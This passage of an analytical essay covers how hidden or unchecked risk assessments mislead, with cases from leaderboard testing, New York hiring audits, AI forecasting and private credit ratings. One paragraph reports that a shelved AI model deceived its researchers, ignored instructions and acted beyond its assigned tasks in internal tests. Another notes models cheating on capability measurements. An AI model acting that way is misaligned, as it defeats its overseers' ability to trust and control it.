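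Private testing also gave companies more of the test's prompts. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, training a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three.

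### New York's missing hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from that group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law, though the city's law doesn't forbid ratios below that level.

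For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits on 391 employers' websites in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13. The researchers couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law's definition, which depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". It is an example of Dye's problem, because outsiders don't know which employers have an audit to hide.

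The published audits looked reassuring, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), a companion study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports claims from people in the auditing industry that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

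Employers had a good reason to withhold bad results. A posted audit could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, while the fine for not posting was $500 to $1,500 a day and the city mostly waited for complaints before enforcing the rule. None of this proves that employers chose which audits to publish based on the results. The auditors' impressions could be wrong, and the students' sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Still, an applicant who judged hiring software only by the posted audits would probably think it fairer than it is.

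Later counts found a few more reports. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a public tracker that had recorded 25 companies with posted audits, two of which had since removed them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports by early November 2024. Even in these reports, missing demographic data could hide a low ratio.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144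 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that state auditors re-examined 32 companies the city had already reviewed. The city had found one problem among those companies, and the state found at least 17 potential ones. Timko and Schmidt also report that the city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

The state auditors' result shows that a determined investigator can find much more than the city did. But a law requiring publication works poorly when employers decide whether it applies to them and nobody else has a list of the audits they commissioned.

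### Models that never come out

AI developers usually publish their safety findings when they release a model, so a model they decide not to release may never get a public safety document. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model's problems in internal tests included failing to follow instructions, trying to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acting beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

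Shelving the model was presumably good for safety, and OpenAI did more than it had to by confirming the decision. But test results from a failed model are especially useful to other researchers, who want to know how often current training methods produce a deceptive model and which tests catch it. Suppose developers train ten models, two fail their safety tests, and the developers publish documents only for the other eight. Someone who read all eight would find no failures, even though one in five of the models trained had failed.

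This selection happens even if every published document is complete and honest. It also matters for people outside research, because a developer can use a model internally without selling it.

### A register of commissioned assessments

If readers are misled because they don't know which assessments exist, a public register could help. A company and its assessor would record each assessment when the company commissioned it, before either knew the result. The entry would list the assessor, the subject, the main questions and the expected completion date. They would later add whether the report had been published, and if not, why. The report could stay confidential. If a company had commissioned three assessments and released one, readers would see this and could ask about the other two.

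Medicine has a similar system. Since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told its member journals to publish clinical trials only if the researchers registered them before enrolling the first patient. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that issuers disclose the preliminary credit ratings they had obtained, but it never adopted the rule. The rules it adopted in 2014 don't require issuers to disclose preliminary ratings from agencies they decide not to use. Sangiorgi and Spatt think issuers should have to disclose these ratings, because in their model, revealing which agencies an issuer contacted is enough to remove the bias. A 2008 settlement between New York's attorney general and the three big agencies instead made issuers pay for preliminary ratings. In the model, upfront fees reduce ratings shopping but don't end it.

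A register could also discourage companies from testing at all. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller who must disclose any test results may prefer not to run the test, since buyers can't hold it to results it doesn't have. Sangiorgi and Spatt don't find this problem in their model, but the objection is serious for AI because companies can choose how hard to look for dangerous behaviour. The best answer is probably to require certain assessments as well as registering them. Otherwise the register would penalise companies that test a lot and publish selectively, but not companies that barely test.

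The register's boundaries would also be hard to set. A company could move sensitive work to its own staff, ask an assessor for informal advice before signing anything, or agree with the assessor that the findings would never be written down. It could also commission one assessment and choose among several analyses of the same data, so the entry should describe the planned method. New York's experience suggests that someone other than the company has to decide what belongs on the register and have the power to look for missing entries. Requiring assessors to register their work independently would help, because a company would then need the assessor's cooperation to hide an assessment.

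Some entries would reveal secrets, such as the existence of an unreleased model. An independent registrar could accept sealed, dated entries and open them after a fixed delay, perhaps six months, or when the company releases or abandons the model. But if the company is already using the model internally, readers might not see the assessment until after the period when it mattered most.

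## How risk estimates are checked against outcomes

A register would list the assessments that exist, but someone would still have to compare their estimates with what happened to judge their accuracy. This requires a stated probability, an event with a deadline and a clear test of whether it occurred, a record that nobody can alter afterwards, and a score for each estimate.

The event being forecast can be hard to define. When METR (2025) looked for a way to forecast the speed of AI progress, one candidate was "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds algorithms that need half as much of it to reach the same performance, its effective compute grows fourfold. But "the same performance" is hard to define for two models of very different ability, because no single benchmark compares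 them fairly. Two forecasters with different predictions could therefore look at the same year of progress and each conclude that they were right.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common score in 1950. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

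B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is each stated probability and o is each outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Imagine that a safety team made four forecasts in January about the following six months:

| Event | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model breaks out of its test environment | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| A model passes a named biology test | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
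| An assessor finds a serious gap in monitoring | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The company delays a release over safety | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

The average is 0.195, only slightly better than the 0.25 the team would have scored by answering 50% every time. The delayed release accounts for most of the error.

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a team believes an event has probability p but states f, its expected score on that event is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Only the second term depends on what the team states, and it is zero only if the team states what it believes.

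A good score requires both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to separate the events that happen from those that don't. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Researchers therefore split the score into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination.

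### Why rare events need so many forecasts

The same formula shows why the Brier score is a weak check on small probabilities. If a class of accidents happens 3% of the time, an assessor who gives it a 1% probability has an expected score of 0.0295, compared with 0.0291 for an assessor who correctly gives 3%. Understating the risk threefold makes the score about 1% worse. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would be about 10% worse, but neither score can make up for having too few outcomes.

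A more direct check is to count the accidents. Suppose a checker accepts a 5% chance of wrongly faulting an accurate assessor and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose 1% should have been 3%. The standard formula then gives roughly 240 resolved forecasts. In a set that size, a true rate of 1% would produce 2.4 accidents on average and a rate of 3% would produce 7.2. (Because accidents come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives about 260.)

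An organisation with 40 such forecasts is unlikely to settle the question alone. Even if the true rate were 3%, it would have a 30% chance of seeing no accidents at all. It would need at least three accidents to reject the 1% figure, and that would happen only about 12% of the time. Six organisations with 40 comparable forecasts each could settle the question by pooling them.

Credit raters can check their estimates against bond defaults, and hurricane forecasters get new outcomes every season. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a company that put the chance of one at 1% a year would get only one outcome a year to check that estimate against. The 240 forecasts would have to concern smaller accidents, such as an AI agent deleting data without permission.

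Pooling also depends on the strong assumptions that the organisations mean the same thing by an accident, that their errors are similar, and that the outcomes are independent. If all six stated a risk of 1%, and the true rate was 1% at five of them but 13% at the sixth, the average true rate would be 3% and all six would fail the pooled test. A correlation of just 0.02 among the outcomes within each organisation would make 240 forecasts equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and a flaw in monitoring software that all six used would reduce that number further.

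A trusted scorer could hold all six sets of forecasts, so the organisations wouldn't have to show them to one another. They would still need to agree on the questions beforehand, which is difficult if every assessor writes its own questions for a single client.

### Tests and thresholds as substitutes

Forecasters can get results sooner by predicting test scores. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the longest time horizon that METR would measure on its software tasks by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured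 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

That doubt was justified. METR got three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, depending on how it treated cheating. The lowest is below Cotra's January range and the highest is far above it, so the forecast, which gave a number and a date, also needed a rule for how to treat cheating.

A company's own capability thresholds can also serve as events against which to check risk estimates. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when overall progress runs, or looks set to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its IPO filing in early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public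 report as evidence that the company had already met it.

The first condition is a number that people can forecast. The second is a judgement about causes, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Outsiders would therefore have trouble agreeing on when the threshold was crossed.

### Classified forecasts in Canada

Secret forecasts can be well calibrated even though nobody outside can embarrass the forecaster, as the work of the Canadian government's intelligence analysts shows. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave forecasts one of nine values from 0 to 10 out of 10 in internal versions of their reports, but left the numbers out of the finished versions. One forecast gave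 a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts and 1,943 of those had numbers. Two experts from outside the division worked out what had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, often because the wording was too loose. The researchers excluded these and 48 others, which left 1,514.

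The analysts' Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of such events would have scored 0.240. Compared with that baseline, the analysts' discrimination lowered their score by 0.182 and their calibration error raised it by 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of even odds. Most of the error was excess caution, since likely events happened more often than the analysts had stated and unlikely ones less often. The caution was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policy.

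Mandel and Barnes also checked whether the forecasts they had left out could have weakened the result. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they gave unclear outcomes partial scores, and to 0.097 when they treated forecasts without numbers as 50%, but both scores are still good. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined 3,622 forecasts and translated words such as "likely" into numbers. They could code only 2,013 of the forecasts, but these were again well calibrated and too cautious, and they found no evidence that the topics had been easy.

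So secret forecasts can still be well calibrated. Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability helped, because the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and to sceptical readers across government. A private AI assessment may or may not have readers like that. The study also can't show whether publication would have made the forecasts better or worse, because it has no published forecasts by the same analysts for comparison. Its sample may also be skewed towards good forecasters, since an agency with a poor record might not have let anyone score it.

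The result also doesn't easily apply to rare disasters. The 0.240 figure implies that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, which is far higher than the rate of AI catastrophes. The analysts' scale had no step between 0 and 10%, so they couldn't distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

The Canadian case shows that forecasts can be scored without publishing the reports that contain them. The government kept the reports secret, but researchers could score the forecasts and publish the totals. Without that work, even the analysts' managers would not have had a measure of the analysts' accuracy, and Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom keep such records. An AI company could make the opposite mistake by publishing every risk report and never checking any of them against outcomes.

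### What outsiders learned from published AI forecasts

When a forecast is published, people who had no part in it can notice that it has gone wrong. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030.

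Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists in April 2025. Readers could see that most participants were wrong about the timing by more than five years, and that the median expert had associated this capability with a fivefold increase in risk. If one developer had commissioned the survey and kept it private, officials elsewhere would have seen o3's test result without knowing how much experts had expected that capability to increase risk.

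The 1.5% figure was also a judgement, so it doesn't show that the risk had risen to that level. A later survey suggests treating it with some caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete three core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily have been chance. The virologists in the survey did worst, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

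Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Across the two surveys, forecasters had underestimated AI's performance on a test of knowledge and overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work. Anyone who checked the forecasts against only one of these proxies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate AI.

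Forecasts about AI research itself are even harder to settle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published on 16 August 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives dated forecasts. One is for when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. The update links to saved copies of the forecasts, so nobody can quietly revise them.

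Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's November estimate for Anthropic to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. They moved their forecasts earlier and started looking for what was wrong with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

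If 1.7 is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92 on that question, which is very poor. But about one in 25 events that a good forecaster puts at 4% should happen. METR's estimate is also much less certain than a bond default. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the truth is near 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the August model's forecast was not wrong. Outsiders published their forecasts in full and then had to check them against a measurement whose basis is mostly secret.

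The numbers are also easy to confuse. Kokotajlo's August inputs included a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI had multiplied research labour by 1.7. This looks like the November figure, but research needs more than labour, so multiplying labour by 1.7 speeds up progress by considerably less.

Forecasters can also score themselves in public. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded a scenario they had helped publish in April 2025. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They had also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

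A spreadsheet of the results is public, so a critic can recombine them. For example, averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% rather than the reported 65%. But the prediction about the largest training runs was hard to grade, because so little is public about how much computing power companies use.

### Probabilities in AI risk reports

Companies' own risk reports contain much less that can be scored. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By August Anthropic rated the risk "low", and METR agreed. Neither rating can be given a Brier score, because neither states a probability. Readers also can't tell how much the risk went up between February and August, since "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

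Vague descriptions of probability have misled decision-makers before. In 1961 American military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement. Companies that prefer words could assign a number to each one, as the Canadian analysts did.

Anthropic's August statement that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two is at least checkable, but it's a poor forecast. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Nobody can measure research speed finely enough to distinguish 1.97, which would make the public statement right, from 2.03, which would make it wrong. If Anthropic had given a probability that the true factor was above two, readers would have known how unsure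 the company was, and someone could have scored the estimate later.

### Sealed forecasts

A company that won't publish a forecast can still commit to it. It would write the question, the rule for deciding the outcome, the date and the probability in a file, run the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publish only the fingerprint. When it released the file months later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and detect even a single altered digit. The file should also contain random text. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording of the question could try every whole percentage from 0 to 100 until the fingerprint matched.

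A company can't change a sealed forecast, but it could seal ten copies of the same question with ten different probabilities and open only the most accurate one. A register would therefore have to count every sealed forecast, and should give the worst possible score to any that the company refuses to open. Someone other than the company should determine whether the forecast events happened. Embedded assessors could do this for events inside a company that the public would never hear about, then publish the score without describing the events, much as Mandel and Barnes did.

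The questions also need to be chosen carefully. A company largely controls whether it delays a release, so its forecast about a delay is partly a statement of its plans. It has less control over whether an outside team will get past its safeguards by June. If six developers each sealed forecasts on 40 questions from a common list every year, the scorer would have 240 forecasts within a year, though only some would concern events with a probability as low as 1%.

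Sealed forecasts can't be checked in time to help anyone decide whether this year's model is safe, but they would give a regulator some basis for deciding how much to trust the company's next confidential estimate.

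## What private credit ratings show about accuracy

Private credit ratings come closest to a measured test of whether secret risk estimates are less accurate than public ones. American life insurers hold tens of thousands of bonds with public ratings and thousands with confidential private letter ratings. Both kinds of rating use the same scale, from AAA for the safest bonds to D for those in default, and both count equally when regulators calculate how much capital an insurer needs. Some bonds default every year, so researchers can compare publicly and privately rated bonds with the same grade and see which kind defaults more often. They don't need the private reports, because insurers have to list their bonds in regulatory filings, with the rating category and a code that marks private ratings.

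The evidence so far suggests that private ratings of investment-grade bonds, which are those rated BBB- or better, have been too generous, but secrecy is only one of several possible reasons. Bonds rated below BBB- are called high-yield. One step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB-, is called a notch.

### How a rating sets an insurer's capital

Insurers hold capital so that they can still pay policyholders after losing money on investments. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) explains that American states ask insurers to calculate a capital ratio that includes a charge for the risk of each asset. The charge for a rated bond is its value multiplied by a percentage that depends on its rating. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their rules, sets the percentages.

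Until 2021, only six rating bands determined how much capital insurers needed for their bonds. Every bond from AAA to A- had a charge of 0.39%, so an insurer with $100 million of A- bonds needed $390,000 of capital for them, the same as for safer AAA bonds that paid less interest. Insurers therefore had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds in each band. The NAIC's reform replaced the six bands with 20, which cut the charge for AAA bonds to 0.16% and raised it for A- bonds to 1.02%, or $1.02 million on the same $100 million. Before the reform, a rating one notch too generous often didn't reduce the capital an insurer needed, but afterwards it almost always did.

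The NAIC proposed the new charges in 2017, and they took effect at the end of 2021. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds meanwhile grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Zawacki (2026), of S&P Global, attributes the growth to the expansion of private debt markets and insurers' search for higher yields. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential.

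If confidentiality were the only reason, the reform should have made little difference to which insurers used private ratings. To test this, Drexler and Polacek calculated how much the new charges would have cost each insurer on the bonds it held at the end of 2017. Among insurers with more than $1 billion in assets, those facing higher costs had put a larger share of their money into privately rated bonds as early as 2018. Drexler and Polacek found no clear effect among smaller insurers.

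*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) did a similar analysis with portfolios from the end of 2020. An insurer whose exposure to the reform was one standard deviation higher increased the private share of its bonds by an extra 0.77 percentage points, about half of the 1.57% that the average insurer held before the reform. The paper found no sign of the shift before late 2021, and the shift was still growing at the end of 2024. In the Chicago study, the effect peaked in 2021 and had gone by 2025. Despite the different timing, both studies found that insurers facing higher charges turned more to private ratings. A change in capital charges doesn't make a borrower's information more sensitive, so confidentiality can't be the whole explanation.

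### The Chicago Fed study

Drexler and Polacek used life insurers' filings on bonds they bought from 2020 to 2025, counting each security once however many insurers held it. This gave them about 86,000 securities, about 10,000 of which had private ratings. They had enough detail to compare the prices of 57,019. They calculated each one's spread, which is the extra yield over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity. A higher spread means buyers wanted more compensation for risk. They compared bonds with the same rating that insurers first bought in the same quarter, adjusting for differences such as maturity, size, industry and whether the issuer had sold the bond privately to a few investors.

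Privately rated bonds had spreads 1.26 percentage points higher. That is about the difference between publicly rated bonds at A- and those three notches lower, at BBB-.

The gap varied by type of bond. It was 222 basis points for ordinary bonds sold on the public market, 59 for ordinary bonds sold privately, and 16 for asset-backed securities sold privately, though the 16-point gap could have been due to chance. Roughly three-quarters of the privately rated securities in the comparison were sold privately, so the 126-point average probably overstates the gap for a typical one.

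The default records of bonds bought between 2020 and 2024 are more direct evidence about the ratings:

| Rating category | Private ratings: defaults | Private ratings: rate per year | Public ratings: defaults | Public ratings: rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment grade | 34 | 0.43% | 53 | 0.09% |
| High-yield | 30 | 0.80% | 119 | 0.87% |
| All | 64 | 0.55% | 172 | 0.23% |

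If the private investment-grade bonds had defaulted at the same rate as the public ones, about seven would have defaulted instead of 34. That difference is too large to be chance if the defaults were independent. They probably weren't fully independent, because a company that fails may have several bonds outstanding, and each one counts separately.

The private ratings were also worse at separating safe bonds from risky ones. With public ratings, high-yield bonds defaulted almost ten times as often as investment-grade bonds, compared with less than twice as often with private ratings.

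If insurers wanted generous ratings only to save capital, it is puzzling that high-yield bonds show no gap, because a single notch usually saves much more capital there. The new charge is 3.15% for a BB+ bond and 6.02% for a BB- bond, while the whole range from AAA to A- spans less than one percentage point. The gap may be missing because generous private ratings lifted some high-yield bonds into investment grade, where their defaults were then counted, but the study doesn't test this.

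Drexler and Polacek counted a bond as defaulted if an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, which covers ratings from CC to D and so includes some bonds that are only close to default. Because that category often comes from a rating, a private rater that was slow to downgrade a failing bond could have kept it out of the count, which would make private raters' record look better than it was.

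In regressions comparing bonds with similar features, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default across the whole sample. That gap is equivalent to about one notch but is only weakly significant. When the sample was split at the median rating of BBB+, the gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches, in the safer half. The regressions showed no gap in the riskier half, so the three-notch estimate applies only to bonds with good ratings.

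### Market prices as a check

When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same spread instead of the same rating, the difference in default rates across the whole sample fell from 0.5 percentage points to about zero. In the safer half, now defined by spread, it was 0.2 points and not statistically significant. Investors had charged issuers of privately rated bonds roughly the right amount for their extra default risk, even though the ratings didn't reflect it.

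The investors in this study were the insurers. An insurer could report a bond to its regulator as A-rated while earning a yield more typical of a BBB bond. The insurer could see the risk, but its capital requirement was based on the rating, not the price. This is why Drexler and Polacek think inflated private ratings are mainly a problem for regulation and not for market efficiency. They are still a problem for policyholders, who depend on the insurer having enough capital and mostly can't judge its bonds for themselves.

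Prices can also make raters more careful. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models a rating agency that publishes a rating before investors trade on the borrower's credit risk. When trading is more informative, the agency's errors are easier to see, so it has a stronger reason to avoid them. Private ratings weaken this effect because most investors can't compare the rating with the price when the bond is sold. Outsiders have to reconstruct the comparison later from insurers' filings, which give the rating once a year and don't name the agency.

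### Default risk and difficulty of resale

Only part of the 126-point gap compensates buyers for defaults. Privately rated bonds are also harder to sell, so buyers want a higher yield on them. When insurers sold publicly issued bonds, they used a broker in 76% of cases if the rating was public and in 21% if it was private. Brokers make selling easier because they can buy large amounts themselves.

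Drexler and Polacek estimated the cost of poor resale from about 160,000 bond sales. After they adjusted for the original price and any change in credit quality, the spread on privately rated bonds was 11 basis points higher on resale, though this difference could have been due to chance. Selling all of life insurers' holdings of an issue added another 36 points compared with a publicly rated bond, for a total of 47. By a rough calculation, the extra default risk is similar to the difference between a BBB and a BBB- bond, which is worth about 57 points of spread. Resale cost and default risk together leave about 20 points unexplained, but the estimates are too rough for this to mean much.

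A credit rating is supposed to predict default, not how easily an investor can sell the bond. Treating the whole spread gap as rating error would imply that private ratings were three notches too high on average, but the default record supports an error of about one notch.

Secrecy may itself make the bonds harder to sell, because a buyer who can't see the rating, or doesn't trust it, will probably want a discount even if the rating is accurate. Drexler and Polacek think this explains some of the resale cost, though they can't separate it from other reasons these bonds are hard to sell.

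This result is in some tension with the earlier one about prices. If part of the spread on privately rated bonds compensates investors for the difficulty of reselling them, those bonds should default slightly less often than publicly rated bonds with the same spread. But the two kinds defaulted about equally often. The estimates aren't precise enough to show whether investors slightly undercharged for default risk.

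### Two bonds from the same company

Privately rated bonds often come from riskier companies, so Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds from the same company, using annual filings from 2020 to 2024. In a simple comparison, privately rated bonds had capital charges 0.85 percentage points higher than publicly rated ones, as expected from riskier borrowers. But when the same company had both kinds in the same year, the privately rated bond's charge was about 1.9 points lower, after adjusting for maturity, collateral and other contract terms. Bonds that switched between public and private ratings showed a similar difference of about 1.8 points.

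Yields again suggest that the private ratings were less accurate. Privately rated bonds yielded 95 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. However, two bonds from the same company did not differ significantly in yield, so investors treated them as about equally risky even though their ratings put them in different capital categories.

These comparisons control for differences between companies better than the Chicago study does. They don't include defaults, though, so when a private and a public rating disagree, the public one could be too harsh. Very few bonds switch from public to private ratings each year, and a bond that does may also change rating agency, so a switch doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. Capital charges also rise steeply near the bottom of the scale, so a few very risky companies could account for much of the 1.9-point average.

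Judged by their bonds' ratings, the insurers most exposed to the reform's new charges appeared to have moved into safer bonds. Gschossmann and colleagues estimated that inflated private ratings accounted for roughly half of that improvement.

### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a third group of researchers, Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi, compared losses on privately and publicly rated bonds. Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) summarises their finding that private ratings are "systematically more inflated and less accurate than public ratings". The study measured how often insurers recorded an impairment, which is a write-down for a loss they don't expect to recover. The Royal Gazette reports that privately rated bonds had about twice the credit losses of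 publicly rated bonds in the same category. Private raters also downgraded their bonds less often, although more of those bonds went bad.

The researchers converted the difference in impairments into a rating difference of about 2.5 to 3.3 notches. They then estimated that life insurers would need up to $4.5 billion more capital if every privately rated bond were rated two notches lower, according to Institutional Investor.

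Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the three firms that issue most of insurers' private ratings, published a detailed reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They argue that an impairment is an accounting decision and not a default, that the study's main measure counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million dollars, and that impairments are rare enough to make any estimate unreliable. They add that the strongest results came from high-yield bonds, which are only about 10% of privately rated holdings, but the capital estimate applied a two-notch cut to all of those holdings. Even if the result is right, they consider it small, at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the capital that life insurers hold.

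KBRA has an interest in the outcome because issuers and insurers pay for its ratings, but most of these objections are reasonable. The table shows how each one applies to the three studies.

| Objection | Li, Oh and Ricciardi | Drexler and Polacek | Gschossmann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impairment is a poor proxy | Applies | Used a category for bonds in or near default | Compared capital charges and yields, not losses |
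| Few events | Applies | Applies in part: 34 private and 53 public investment-grade defaults | Doesn't apply |
| Extrapolation from riskier bonds | Applies to the capital estimate | Found the gap among safer bonds | Applied an average from a subset of bonds to all private ratings |
| Modest effect on capital | About $4 billion to $4.5 billion | No industry estimate | $7.3 billion to $8.1 billion in bond charges |

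The Chicago study, which came out three months after KBRA's reply, weakens KBRA's point about extrapolation because it found inflated ratings among the investment-grade bonds that make up most private holdings. But it found the problem mainly in these safer bonds, while the Columbia study found it mainly in riskier ones. The different measures of loss might explain this conflict. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the claim that private ratings have been too generous on average is much more reliable than any figure for a particular grade.

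KBRA calculates that an extra $4 billion in required capital would lower the industry's ratio of capital to its regulatory benchmark from 868% to 830%. The $4 billion is a small share of the capital insurers hold, but it would raise their required capital by almost 5%. Gschossmann and colleagues got a similar figure of about 4%. Insurers also differ widely in how much they rely on private ratings. At the end of 2024, six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds by face value, and another nine had them on 30% to 50%. Errors in private ratings could affect these 15 insurers much more than the average insurer.

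It is unclear whether particular raters are to blame, because the Columbia paper's data don't identify who rated each bond. KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, another of the main private raters, say they use the same standards for public and private ratings, and Morningstar called the paper's conclusions "severely flawed", according to The Royal Gazette. If the agencies published default records for their private ratings, separately from their public ones, researchers could test whether the standards are the same without seeing any confidential report.

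More defaults may soon provide better evidence about how accurate the ratings are. Rosanes notes in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* that default rates in private credit have reached record highs, although that market is broader than the rated bonds insurers hold.

### The regulators' withdrawn report

The NAIC had found a similar gap two years earlier. In a June 2024 report, it compared private ratings of 109 securities with its own analysts' assessments. The private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher, so a security that the NAIC's analysts considered BBB would typically have a private rating close to A. The difference was larger for smaller rating firms, according to Gschossmann and colleagues. Rating agencies disputed the report, and the NAIC withdrew it in May 2025.

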